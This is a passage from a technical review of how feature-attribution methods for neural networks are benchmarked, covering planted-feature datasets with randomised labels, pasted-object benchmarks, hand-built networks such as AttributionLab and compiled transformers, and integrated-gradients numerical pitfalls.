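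Factors other than simplicity also influence which features a model uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well features predicted the label and how "available" they were, meaning how likely a model is to use them beyond what their statistics would suggest. The resulting bias was larger in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and it grew with depth. Different training can reduce the problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) trained networks in successive rounds designed to teach them more varied features. The middle layers of networks from later rounds contained more information about the vehicle photographs, although that doesn't prove that the networks' answers depended on it.

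Some recent benchmarks don't check that the model relies on the intended features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and takes the pixels of the shape as the ground truth. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so it is reasonable to count attribution to them as an error. But the paper also assumes that the network's "decision regions" match the shapes, which doesn't follow. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network could recognise a square by its whole area, its straight lines or just its corners.

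### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues deal with this problem by damaging the labels, so that a model cannot be accurate without the planted feature. Take a set of X-ray images labelled "cancer" or "healthy", and a watermark as the planted feature. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each image, keep the original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Alter the image according to its new label, for example by stamping the watermark on every image that is now labelled "cancer".
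3. Train a model on the altered images and new labels, then measure its accuracy on separate test images that went through the same two steps.

Suppose $r=0.6$. A model that reads the medical content perfectly can recover every original label, but the new label agrees with the original only 60% of the time. If $r$ were 0.3, the model would do best to give the opposite of the original label, and it would be right 70% of the time. Without the watermark, the highest accuracy a model can expect is therefore

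$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

The cap is lowest at $r=0.5$, where the new labels are coin flips. The watermark predicts the new label perfectly, so a model whose expected accuracy is above the cap must be using the watermark, regardless of its architecture or training. With more than two classes, the experimenter chooses a probability $R_{ij}$ that original label $i$ becomes new label $j$, and the cap is the largest of these probabilities. For ten classes and completely random labels, the cap is 10%.

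The accuracy has to come from test images, because a large network can memorise random labels for the images it trained on. A model can also beat the cap by luck on a small test set. With $N$ test images, the probability that a model without access to the watermark reaches accuracy $p$ or more is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

Zhou and colleagues used 200 test images for each pair of classes. With random labels, a model that ignores the watermark has about a 9% chance of getting at least 110 right and a 0.3% chance of getting at least 120 right. For at least 190, or 95% accuracy, the chance is about $1.5\times10^{-44}$. When $r$ is high, the same accuracy is weaker evidence that the model relies on the watermark. At $r=0.9$, a model that recovers every original label and ignores the watermark has a 0.8% chance of getting at least 190 right.

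*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a similar idea from computer security. In a basic backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small trigger to some training images and gives them the same wrong label. If the trained model then gives that label to new images from other classes when they contain the trigger, it must be responding to the trigger.

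Accuracy above the cap proves that a model uses the planted feature, but the model may use other features too. Suppose a model's score is $10w+b$, where $w$ is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and $b$ is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the rest of the image. The model is always right, but the rest of the image affects the score, so an attribution method should give it some credit. Zhou and colleagues accept that a model with 95% accuracy may be "distracted" by other features, but consider the effect negligible because it can explain at most 5% of the predictions. This reasoning covers only distractions that change the predicted label, while most attribution methods explain the score.

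### Counting the places where nothing was added

A model can also use the absence of a feature. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A model could use only the top edge, predicting "positive" if a watermark is there and "negative" if not. For a negative image, the correct attribution would highlight the empty top edge. A benchmark that accepts only the watermark at the bottom would score this attribution as wrong.

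Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution to any place that one of the manipulations could have changed. They call these places the joint effective region. If a watermark can appear anywhere inside a rectangle, the whole rectangle counts, in images with and without the watermark. This makes the test more lenient, because a method that wrongly highlights only the bottom edge still gets full marks when the model uses only the top edge.

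### Results on bird photographs

For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, in four pairs that networks easily confuse. A network trained on all eight species mistook 33 of 100 Forster's terns for common terns. The researchers then chose five manipulations that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident: blurring the outer part of the image, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, and stamping a watermark.

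They trained 100 copies of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, each on a random pair of similar species and a random manipulation. The labels were completely random ($r=0.5$), and only the positive images were altered. In 70% of the runs, the network reached a test accuracy above 95%, and the analysis used these networks. Its score is the share of total attribution that falls inside the joint effective region $R$:

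$$\text{Attr}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|a_i|}{\sum_{i}|a_i|}$$

Zhou and colleagues expected values close to 100%, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A uniform map would have scored 40%. The average pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as the average pixel outside it. Because the formula adds up absolute values, faint noise spread over the rest of the image can lower the score considerably.

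The methods often detected the watermark better in images that had one than in images that didn't. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network looks for a watermark and answers "negative" by default when it finds none. LIME can hide an existing watermark and measure how the output changes, but hiding patches of an unmarked image will almost never create one. So a saliency map can be misleading about a negative prediction even if it is informative about a positive one.

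Zhou and colleagues also tracked attribution during training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, it must be relying more on the manipulation, so attribution to the manipulated region should rise too. It rose clearly with SHAP for watermarks, but for the other methods and manipulations the rise was slight or hidden by noise.

They then trained another 100 networks with five levels of visibility for each manipulation, such as watermark text from 7 to 15 pixels high, keeping the region the same. SHAP on watermarks was again the only combination with a consistent trend, giving more attribution to larger text. This has limited practical use, because people are more likely to need an attribution method for artifacts they can't easily see.

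For the last experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so that the birds became more and more informative. They trained 120 networks, half of them on pairs of species that look very different, and all of them reached more than 95% accuracy. Here the correct attribution is less obvious. They treated the altered region $M$ and the rest of the image $O$ as two features and used Shapley values to divide the accuracy above 50% between them. Write $a(O)$ for the accuracy the model could reach with only the rest of the image. For a perfect model, the region's share is

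$$\frac{\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12\big(1-a(O)\big)}{0.5}=1.5-a(O)\;\ge\;1.5-r$$

For example, at $r=0.8$ the region should get at least 70%. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as expected. The plain gradient stayed close to the predicted range only for images with a watermark. The other manipulations showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which Zhou and colleagues found concerning.

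It may be less of a problem than they suggest. They calculate $a(O)$ by assuming that the model can't distinguish between images that agree outside the region. At $r=1$, the species determines whether there is a watermark, so $a(O)$ is 1 for a perfect model even if the network doesn't use the bird at all. The bird then gets half the credit, much as body mass index got credit in the mortality model without being an input. Shah and colleagues' results make it quite possible that some networks used only the manipulation at every value of $r$. Under an output-change definition, the correct attribution for such a network would stay at 100% instead of falling. Accuracy can't show whether a network did this at $r=1$, because the cap is then 100% as well. The results at $r=0.5$ are much stronger evidence against the methods.

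Zhou and colleagues, who ran similar experiments on text, recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on an attribution method. Developers would train a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check that the method highlights it.

### Earlier datasets with pasted objects

Zhou and colleagues developed their procedure partly in response to two earlier benchmarks that combined objects and backgrounds from different photographs. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of objects into ten kinds of scenes, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both networks on images with either the object or the scene removed.

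| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so each network depended on the part it was trained to name. Yang and Kim claim only that the objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and these results support that claim well.

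Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks on data in which every image of some scenes contained a dog and no image of the others did. The number of scenes with dogs ranged from one to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the dog identified the scene, so they expected it to matter most to that network. Removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can recognise the scene from the background alone, and this one usually did when the dog was removed. The drop in accuracy still suggests that the dog mattered, but part of it could have occurred because the network had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog.

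The results are less convincing as a scale of importance. Yang and Kim report that the accuracy drop generally shrinks as dogs appear in more scenes, but it doesn't shrink steadily. It was 19 points with one scene, 18 with five and 14 with six, then practically disappeared from seven onwards. These accuracies therefore don't justify a benchmark that requires attribution to fall steadily from one scene to ten.

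Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made a stronger claim about a simpler dataset, in which they placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network reached 97% accuracy on backgrounds without animals, so they concluded that it had learned the false association. Their ground truth assigned all the importance to the background.

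Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was also highly accurate on animals without backgrounds. This is another case of the OR problem, because either part is enough, so success with one doesn't show that the model ignores the other. They also noticed that a background with a dog-shaped hole reveals that there was a dog. Attribution along the edge of the hole could therefore come from the animal's outline, although the benchmark would count it as attribution to the background.

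The scoring adds another difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its visual similarity to the ground truth, where 1 means identical. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. They also used a more relaxed ground truth, which weighted the background by the method's own attribution map for the same background without the animal. All 15 methods then scored at least 0.78, and one of the two that had scored below 0.08 now scored highest, at 0.98. The second comparison measures whether a method is consistent with itself more than whether it is correct.

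A small example shows why the choice of test matters. Let $A$ and $B$ be two features that both equal 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and let a network choose the class by the sign of its score. A feature is "kept alone" when the other feature is set to 0, and "randomised" when it takes its value from a random image.

| Score | $A$ kept alone | $B$ kept alone | $A$ randomised | $B$ randomised | Size of score with $B$ randomised |
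|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% | always 1 |
| $2A+B$ | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1 or 3 |
| $B$ | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | always 1 |

Testing $A$ alone, as Adebayo and colleagues tested the backgrounds, gives the same result for the first two networks. Also testing $B$ alone distinguishes them, but the zeros may be unlike anything in the training data. Randomising avoids this problem, but the two networks then have identical accuracies and differ only in their scores, even though $B$ provides a third of the second network's score when both features equal 1. Shah and colleagues therefore compared their networks' scores as well as their accuracy before concluding that the networks ignored the vehicles.

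### Checking reliance with altered inputs

In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a better check. They trained networks to estimate age groups from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. They then added the tag to untagged test images that the network had assigned to other age groups. The network's "spurious score" is the share of these images that it then assigned to the pre-puberty group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and each of three planted signals.

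The check puts the tag in conflict with the rest of the image to show which of them decides the prediction. It doesn't show that the network ignores everything else, since the network $2A+B$ would get a perfect spurious score for $A$ even though it also uses $B$. Adebayo and colleagues could look for false alarms because they had verified that some networks relied on the planted signal and others didn't. They found that attribution methods could highlight the signal even when the network didn't rely on it. With only the reliant networks, they would have counted the same highlighting as a success.

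An experimenter who wants to use a trained model as ground truth can combine these checks as follows:

1. Replace the planted feature with one from another class and leave the rest of the image alone. The prediction should follow the planted feature. If the feature can be absent, add it to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it, and report the two results separately.
2. Keep the planted feature and replace everything else. If the scores stay the same, the planted feature can receive all the credit. If only the labels stay the same, other features also contribute, and the ground truth has to include them.
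3. Take the replacements from other images in the dataset where possible. Zhou and colleagues warn against measuring reliance by blacking out the other pixels, because of the unseen-data effect. If the test has to leave gaps, train on images with the same gaps, as in FunnyBirds.
4. Alter parts of the planted feature too. A network that still recognises a square without its sides is using less than the whole shape.
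5. If there are several planted features, test every combination of them separately, as the SMERF benchmark does.
6. Train a control network on data where the feature has no relation to the label, and confirm that adding the feature doesn't change its output. *Feature salience* (2026) includes data for such a control. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a watermark, and in another, half of all the images have one. The check is still necessary, because a network could use the unrelated watermark as a suppressor.
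7. Repeat the checks for every network, including networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

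## Writing the network by hand so that its reasoning is known

Even a network that passes all these checks is only partly understood, because the checks cover only what the experimenter thought to vary. Some researchers avoid the problem by setting the weights by hand. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, argue that this is easier than designing a training set that rules out every quirk a network might learn. Handcrafted models are still rare in benchmarks because, according to Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) in *XAI-Units*, people train real models on data instead of writing them.

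Zhang and colleagues wrote AttributionLab's main network by hand to identify the most common colour in an image. The network detects the colour of each pixel, counts the pixels of each colour and turns the counts into probabilities.

### Detecting a number

The smallest building block recognises one whole number. It starts with a test of whether $x$ is greater than $i$, made only of ReLU units:

$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

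If $x$ is a whole number no greater than $i$, both inner units output 0. For every larger whole number, their outputs differ by exactly 1. A number equals $N$ if it is greater than $N-1$ but not greater than $N$, so subtracting one test from another gives the detector:

$$I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For $N=5$, the units produce these values:

| $x$ | ReLU$(x-4)$ | ReLU$(x-5)$ | ReLU$(x-6)$ | $I_{>4}$ | $I_{>5}$ | $I_5$ |
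|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the detector makes no mistakes on images. Between whole numbers, its response rises linearly from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5, then falls linearly back to 0 at 6.

### From numbers to colours

A pixel's colour consists of three numbers $(r,g,b)$ for red, green and blue. To detect the colour $(R,G,B)$, the network adds three number detectors and subtracts 2:

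$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big)$$

A pixel of the orange $(255,127,0)$ matches all three detectors, so the output is $3-2=1$. The pixel $(255,127,1)$ looks the same to a person but matches only two, so the output is 0. A convolutional layer with 1 by 1 kernels applies this calculation to every pixel separately and produces one map per colour, with a 1 wherever that colour occurs.

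### Counting the pixels

To count the pixels of a colour, the network has to add up the values in that colour's map. The simple version uses kernels whose weights are all 1 and moves each kernel by its own width, so no pixel counts twice. A 3 by 3 kernel followed by a 2 by 2 kernel reduces a 6 by 6 map to a single total.

A trained network would hardly ever have such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version with irregular ones. Each step now takes two layers. The first applies several kernels to the same patch, with weight $w_{ij}$ for pixel $j$ in kernel $i$, and the second adds the results with weights $m_i$. The total is still a plain count if every pixel ends up with a weight of 1:

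$$\sum_i w_{ij}\,m_i=1\quad\text{for every } j$$

For two pixels $a$ and $b$, the kernels $0.3a+0.8b$ and $0.7a+0.2b$ add up to $a+b$. The experimenter can draw some weights at random and calculate the rest. A ReLU follows each layer and would cut off any negative kernel output, so the first-layer weights generally have to be non-negative, unlike trained weights.

The counts then pass through fully connected layers that leave them unchanged. These layers are there only because image classifiers usually end with some. Finally, a softmax turns the counts $n_c$ into probabilities:

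$$p_c=\frac{e^{n_c}}{\sum_k e^{n_k}}$$

### The images and their ground truth

Each image has a dark background of colour $(20,20,20)$ and four non-overlapping patches. The patches are triangles, squares or circles of random size, each with its own colour. Each pixel in a patch has a 50% chance of getting that colour and otherwise keeps the background colour. A map that highlights whole patches evenly therefore puts about half of its attribution on background pixels.

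The label is the colour with the most pixels. In the ground truth, each pixel of the winning colour gets +1, each pixel of another colour gets −1, and background pixels get 0.

Zhang and colleagues justify these values with two properties of the network:

- **Sensitivity:** adding any coloured pixel to the background, or removing one, changes the output.
- **Symmetry:** each of these changes affects the output equally.

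Sensitivity makes every coloured pixel relevant, and symmetry makes them all equally relevant. Both properties hold exactly for the count of a single colour. Removing any orange pixel lowers the orange count by 1, and the pixel's Shapley value with the background as baseline is also 1, so the two definitions give the same value.

After the softmax, symmetry holds only among pixels of the same colour. For an image with five red pixels, three green, two blue and one yellow, the network gives red a probability of 0.83. The last two columns show how much one pixel contributes, measured by removing it.

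| Colour | Pixels | Ground truth per pixel | Contribution to the red count | Contribution to the red probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5 | +1 | 1 | 0.187 |
| Green | 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.064 |
| Blue | 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.022 |
| Yellow | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.008 |

A green pixel matters about eight times as much as a yellow one, because green is the closest rival. The ground truth has the correct signs but doesn't reflect this difference in size. When scoring the maps, Zhang and colleagues rescale negative attributions so that the strongest is −1. A map with exactly the values in the last column would then recover only 64% of the negative ground truth.

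The correct attribution also depends on which output the method explains. The red count doesn't depend on the other colours, so a green pixel's attribution should be 0 if the method explains the count. Zhang and colleagues applied integrated gradients and DeepSHAP to the probability, but applied occlusion to the output before the softmax, where pixels of the losing colours have no effect.

Larger images also cause a numerical problem. If red leads by 20 pixels, its probability differs from 1 by about two billionths, so single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. Removing one red pixel then doesn't change the computed probability, although sensitivity still holds in exact arithmetic. The images are 224 by 224 pixels, so leads of this size are probably common.

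### A switch for the unseen-data effect

A handcrafted network does exactly what its author wrote, even for inputs unlike anything in the dataset. The colour detectors output 0 for any colour outside the design, so the basic network ignores such pixels. To imitate the unseen-data effect in trained networks, Zhang and colleagues added extra channels. Each one computes

$$R(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\Big(1-\sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Big)$$

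where the sum covers the detectors for the target colours and the background. If one of them recognises the pixel, the channel outputs 0. For any other colour, all the extra channels output 1 at that position. They feed into the counting layers through random connections, so an unfamiliar colour distorts the counts.

Black, $(0,0,0)$, looks nearly the same as the background colour, $(20,20,20)$. Neither colour adds to any count, so the network treats them the same unless it has the extra channels, which make every black pixel disturb it. Black is also the usual baseline for many attribution methods. An experimenter can therefore run the same method on the same images with and without the extra channels to test how the unseen-data effect distorts perturbation scores.

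The cleanest way to remove the Unseen Data Effect is to set the random connections to zero and change nothing else. It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues did this. They label one set of results "without Unseen Data Effect", but describe the network used for it as having uniform counting weights and still containing the extra channels. If the counting weights also changed, the comparison varied more than one factor.

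### Counting in thirties

The second environment uses black-and-white images, again with four patches where each pixel has a 50% chance of being white. The network counts the white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. For example, the output is 10 for an image with 100 white pixels.

The counting layers work as before. To find the remainder, the network subtracts 0, 30, 60, 90 and so on from the total and sets negative results to zero, which turns 100 into $(100,70,40,10,0,\dots)$. The differences between neighbours are $(30,30,30,10,0,\dots)$. Number detectors then find every entry equal to 30, the next layer cancels those entries, and the last layer adds up what is left.

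The network has 17 layers (ten convolutional and seven fully connected) and 675,033 parameters. Zhang and colleagues compare it with ResNet-8, a small trained image network with 10 layers and 1,227,594 parameters, to show that the handwritten network's scale is realistic.

The ground truth is 1 for every white pixel and 0 for every black one. The white pixels are interchangeable, so symmetry holds, but the earlier definitions assign them different shared values. With 100 white pixels, removing one lowers the output from 10 to 9, so single removal gives each white pixel 1. Shapley values must add up to the output of 10, so each white pixel gets 0.1. This difference disappears when the scores are rescaled.

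The disagreement is more serious with 90 white pixels, where the output is 0. Removing one white pixel raises the output to 29, so single removal gives each of them −29. Their Shapley values must be equal and add up to 0, so they are all 0. A method that computed them exactly would produce a blank map, which the benchmark would count as a complete failure. If the white-pixel counts are spread evenly over the remainders, this happens in about one image in 30.

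Brandt and colleagues had to make a similar choice in their handcrafted network, which recognises small patterns and combines them with AND, OR and NOT. When they trace influence back to the pixels, they divide it among the active inputs of an OR but pass the full amount to each input of an AND. The ground truth therefore follows Shapley values for OR and single removal for AND, even though the network's mechanism is known.

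### How much a handcrafted network resembles a trained one

Zhang and colleagues use AttributionLab to look for counterexamples. A bad score on one convolutional network refutes the claim that a method works on all of them. They usually set the passing threshold at an F1 score of 0.5, where F1 combines the share of the attribution that is correct with the share of the ground truth recovered. Passing proves much less, because the method could still fail on another network.

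This argument is sound, but a counterexample matters in practice only if the method could also fail in the same way on a trained network. The narrow detectors make that doubtful for some methods. For example, when integrated gradients is applied to an orange pixel with the correct background colour as the baseline, the three colour values change by $235+107+20=362$ in total along the path. The orange detector responds only when the remaining differences add up to less than 1, so the whole change in the orange count happens in the last 1/362 of the path. An approximation that takes the slope at the midpoint of each of 50 equal steps misses this change and gives the pixel a score of 0. With 300 steps, one midpoint falls within that last part of the path, and the score is about 1.2 instead of 1.

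SmoothGrad would have even more trouble. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each colour value, only about one noisy copy in 12,000 keeps an orange pixel within the detector's range. Training seems unlikely to produce units this selective, since a photograph of an orange object contains many shades of orange. A bad score for either method could therefore be due to the detectors and not indicate how the method behaves on ordinary networks.

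*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) gives some evidence that such design choices matter. Hao set the weights of networks that read text one symbol at a time. Two of them decide whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" somewhere before a "b". One keeps counters, while the other tracks which of several states it is in. They give the same answer for every string, but their heatmaps are very different. For the string "aacb", input times gradient credits only the final "b" in the state-tracking network, although the answer also depends on an earlier "a".

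Occlusion fails on the state-tracking network for another reason. It replaces a symbol with zeros, which resets the network to its starting state, so removing one symbol also erases the effect of every symbol before it. No real string causes such a reset. This unseen-data effect is an unintended result of how the network was built.

Hao also varied a single constant that controls how close the counting network's units are to their maximum output. All versions classified the strings identically. As the constant rose, the slopes shrank, and input times gradient produced blank heatmaps at a value of 8. Integrated gradients still gave non-zero scores at 64. This ablation is useful because it identifies flat slopes as the cause of the blank heatmaps. However, it doesn't measure how flat the slopes are in a particular trained network, and Hao warns that nobody knows which kind of computation such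 a network has learned.

Handcrafted networks can include some of the noise found in trained weights. Brandt and colleagues imitated it by giving some pixels non-zero weights whose effects cancel out. They concede that trained models are still closer in complexity to real ones. Zhang and colleagues checked some of their findings by eye on VGG16, an image network trained on photographs, and the methods behaved similarly. This supports the claim that the behaviour carries over, but it can't confirm that the behaviour is an error there too, because nobody knows the correct attributions for VGG16.

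### Transformers compiled from programs

AttributionLab covers only convolutional and fully connected networks. Language models use transformers, networks in which "attention heads" move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Setting a transformer's weights one by one would be laborious, but *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that sets them automatically. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can compute. Tracr turns operations on single tokens into fully connected layers and operations between tokens into attention heads.

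One of their programs calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the sequence "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An experimenter could work out a ground-truth attribution for the last output by hand. Replacing either "x" with another letter lowers the output by 1/4, and replacing "a" or "c" with any letter except "x" doesn't change it, so the scores are $(1/4,0,0,1/4)$. If "removal" instead means deleting the token and closing the gap, removing the "a" raises the output from 1/2 to 2/3, so its score is −1/6.

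Lindner and colleagues suggest gradient-based attribution as a future use of Tracr but don't test it. Later projects have mostly used compiled transformers to test circuit discovery, which looks for the parts of a network that carry out a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) compares five such techniques. One uses integrated gradients, but it scores connections inside the network, not input tokens. The handcrafted networks in XAI-Units come with tabular data, so they don't test input attribution on transformers either.

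Compiled transformers share AttributionLab's main weakness. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the weights and activations in these models are zero. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the models often have more layers than they need and much larger internal vectors than usual. Their attention is nearly all-or-nothing. When a head selects a single token, a small change to the input hardly affects the selection, so a gradient method would give little credit to the tokens that determined it. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar".

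Making these models more realistic can change their mechanism, so that the experimenter no longer knows it. Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled network that sorts numbers. The compressed network remained almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's because it encoded each number's target position differently.

Gupta and colleagues tried to keep the mechanism while training new weights. They copied internal values from a run on one input into a run on another, and trained the network to respond as the known program would. They also penalised any change in the output when they copied values into parts of the network that the program doesn't use. The resulting 86 transformers have weights that look much more like ordinary trained ones. Training of the 16 main networks continued until they passed both kinds of copying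 test on every validation example.

Such networks would be good candidates for testing input attribution, but Gupta and colleagues note that the unused parts, which stay inactive on inputs like those in training, may become active on others. Many attribution methods replace tokens with blanks or follow a path through meaningless intermediate values, and in those cases the known program may no longer describe the network.

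## Changing one setting of the attribution method at a time

In AttributionLab, an experimenter can keep the network, the images and the ground truth fixed and change a single setting of an attribution method, so any change in the method's score comes from that setting. Zhang and colleagues ran such ablations on the network that counts colours, with an F1 score of 0.5 as the pass mark.

| Method | What varies | Result at 0.5 |
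|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Black baseline | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | True background colour as baseline | Passes |
| Occlusion | Black baseline | Fails |
| Occlusion | True background colour as baseline | Passes |
| LIME | Felzenszwalb segments | Fails |
| LIME | Quickshift segments | Passes, but fails at 0.6 |
| LIME | SAM segments | Passes, also at 0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | Score ignores signs | Passes |
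| DeepSHAP | Score counts positive or negative credit only | Fails |

The DeepSHAP rows describe the same maps, scored in two ways. The score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, where $a_j$ is a pixel's attribution, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is its ground truth:

$$P=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|a_j|},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|g_j|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because of the absolute values, a pixel with the wrong sign still receives full credit. To test the signs, Zhang and colleagues compare positive attributions with the positive ground truth and negative attributions with the negative ground truth.

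A pass mark of 0.5 is lenient because about half the pixels in each coloured patch have the background colour. A map that evenly covers exactly the right patches therefore has a precision of about 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.67.

### A baseline in an unseen colour

Changing the baseline from black to the true background colour, $(20,20,20)$, made both integrated gradients and occlusion pass instead of fail, mainly by raising their precision.

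Black fails as a baseline because it is itself an unseen colour. In an all-black image, the network's extra channels are active at every pixel, and their random connections distort the counts. When a background pixel changes from black to $(20,20,20)$, the distortion at that position disappears and the counts change. Integrated gradients scores must add up to the total change in the output, so the background pixel receives credit for its share of that change.

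Suppose an image has one orange pixel and one background pixel, and black, an unseen colour, adds 0.4 to the orange count at the first position and −0.3 at the second. The black baseline has an orange count of 0.1, and the real image has a count of 1. The orange pixel's attribution is $1-0.4=0.6$ and the background pixel's is $0-(-0.3)=0.3$, which add up to 0.9, the difference between the two counts. The ground-truth attributions are 1 and 0. On real AttributionLab images, at least half of the 50,176 pixels are background, and Zhang and colleagues observed that integrated gradients gave them positive or negative scores at random. Occlusion has the same problem, because a black square placed on empty background also changes the counts.

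The 0.3 is correct as a comparison with black, since painting that background pixel black would lower the count by 0.3. It is wrong only because the ground truth is defined relative to an empty background. Without the random connections, the same formulas give 1 and 0 even with a black baseline, so the failure requires both the black baseline and the unseen-data effect. In AttributionLab's black-and-white environment, where the background is black, integrated gradients had nearly perfect precision and recall with an all-zero baseline.

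Passing with the true background colour as the baseline is weaker evidence than failing with black. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by $x_i-x'_i$, which is zero for any pixel that equals the baseline. With the true background colour, every background pixel gets zero whatever the network does. If the score ignores signs, precision is automatically perfect, and a program that marked every pixel that differs from the baseline would get an F1 score of 1. The improvement shows that the baseline matters, but much of it would have happened with any network.

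Photographs have no true background colour to use as a baseline. When Zhang and colleagues tried different baselines on VGG16, the network trained on photographs, the maps highlighted different objects in the same picture. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that conveys a complete absence of signal and has a score near zero. On the synthetic images, checking for a score near zero could select the wrong baseline. An image of pure background has a count of 0 for each of the four colours, so each gets a probability of 0.25, whereas a black image has randomly distorted counts and may well give the explained colour a probability near 0.

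### Integrated gradients on one orange pixel

Integrated gradients also has a numerical setting, the number of points at which a program evaluates the slope. The colour detectors respond to such a narrow range of colours that this setting can determine whether the method appears to work. The following figures come from applying the published formulas by hand to the basic orange detector, not from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

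On the way from the background colour to the orange $(255,127,0)$, red rises by 235, green rises by 107 and blue falls by 20. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the path, the remaining differences add up to $362(1-\alpha)$, so the orange detector outputs

$$C(\alpha)=\max\big(0,\;1-362(1-\alpha)\big)$$

In the last stretch, 1/362 of the path, the output climbs from 0 to 1. The slope there is 1 for red and green and −1 for blue, because blue is still too high. Multiplying each channel's total change by its slope and by the length of the stretch gives

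$$a_R=\tfrac{235}{362}\approx0.65,\qquad a_G=\tfrac{107}{362}\approx0.30,\qquad a_B=\tfrac{-20\cdot(-1)}{362}\approx0.06$$

The exact values add up to 1, which is the correct attribution for an orange pixel in the orange count. The detector needs all three colour values equally, but red gets most of the credit because it changes most. Shapley values would give each channel one third. This difference disappears in a heatmap that sums the channels for each pixel.

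Programs replace the integral with a weighted sum, and there are several ways to choose the points. This table shows the results with 50 points:

| Where the program evaluates the slope | Red | Green | Blue | Pixel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Middle of each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of each step | 4.70 | 2.14 | −0.40 | 6.44 |
| Gauss–Legendre points, which crowd towards both ends | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

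All the midpoints miss the part of the path where the detector responds. Sundararajan and colleagues' published formula uses the end of each step, so its last point is the orange pixel itself. The detector's response is at the tip of a peak there, so its slope depends on a software convention. Under the usual convention that a ReLU has a slope of 0 at exactly 0, blue gets the wrong sign, and the sum counts the steep slope as if it lasted for a fiftieth of the path.

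Using more steps makes the pixel's score more accurate, but not steadily. With midpoints, the score is 0 at 100 steps, 1.81 at 200, 1.21 at 300, 0.72 at 500 and 1.09 at 1,000. Someone who tried 50 and then 100 steps would get 0 both times and might conclude that the sum had converged.

Numerical error can also look like the effect of a bad baseline. Starting from black, a background pixel changes by only 60 in total, while the orange pixel changes by 382. In the two-pixel example, a sum over 50 midpoints samples the background pixel's transition but misses the orange pixel's entirely. The orange pixel then scores 0 instead of 0.6, and the background pixel scores 0.36 instead of 0.3. A researcher seeing this map would probably blame the method or the baseline, although much of the error comes from the sum.

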